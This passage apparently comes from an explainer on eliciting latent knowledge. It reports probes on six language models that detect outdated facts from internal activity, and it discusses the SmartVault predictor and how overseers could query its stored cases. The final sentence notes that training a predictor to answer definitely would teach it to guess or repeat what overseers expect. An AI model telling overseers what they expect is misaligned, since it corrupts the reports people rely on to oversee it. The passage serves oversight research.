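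Elbadry and colleagues found evidence of this in six language models. They trained a simple program to predict from a model's internal activity whether a fact had changed since the model's training data ended. Given one fact that had changed and one that hadn't, the program identified the changed one 80 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Methods based on the model's confidence or consistency did little better than chance. If people could check only a fifth of the answers, using the program to choose which ones would catch 63 per cent of the outdated answers, compared with 49 per cent for a method based on how often such facts change.

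The models can't contain news from after their training, so the program presumably relies on clues such as how long someone had already held a post. These clues may play no part in the model's answers. Even so, an ELK method could try to bring out this information, which would be more useful to an overseer than the model's own confidence.

A predictor for the SmartVault could store thousands of past action sequences with the footage that followed, and forecast new footage by finding the closest match. Overseers could ask which past case it used, how closely that case resembles the present one and where the recording came from. If someone had checked on the diamond in the past case, the answer would give them a clue about the diamond now. If the predictor had stored only footage, it would have no record of the diamond's actual state, however accurate its forecast. Training it to give a definite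 answer anyway would only teach it to guess or to repeat what the overseers expect.
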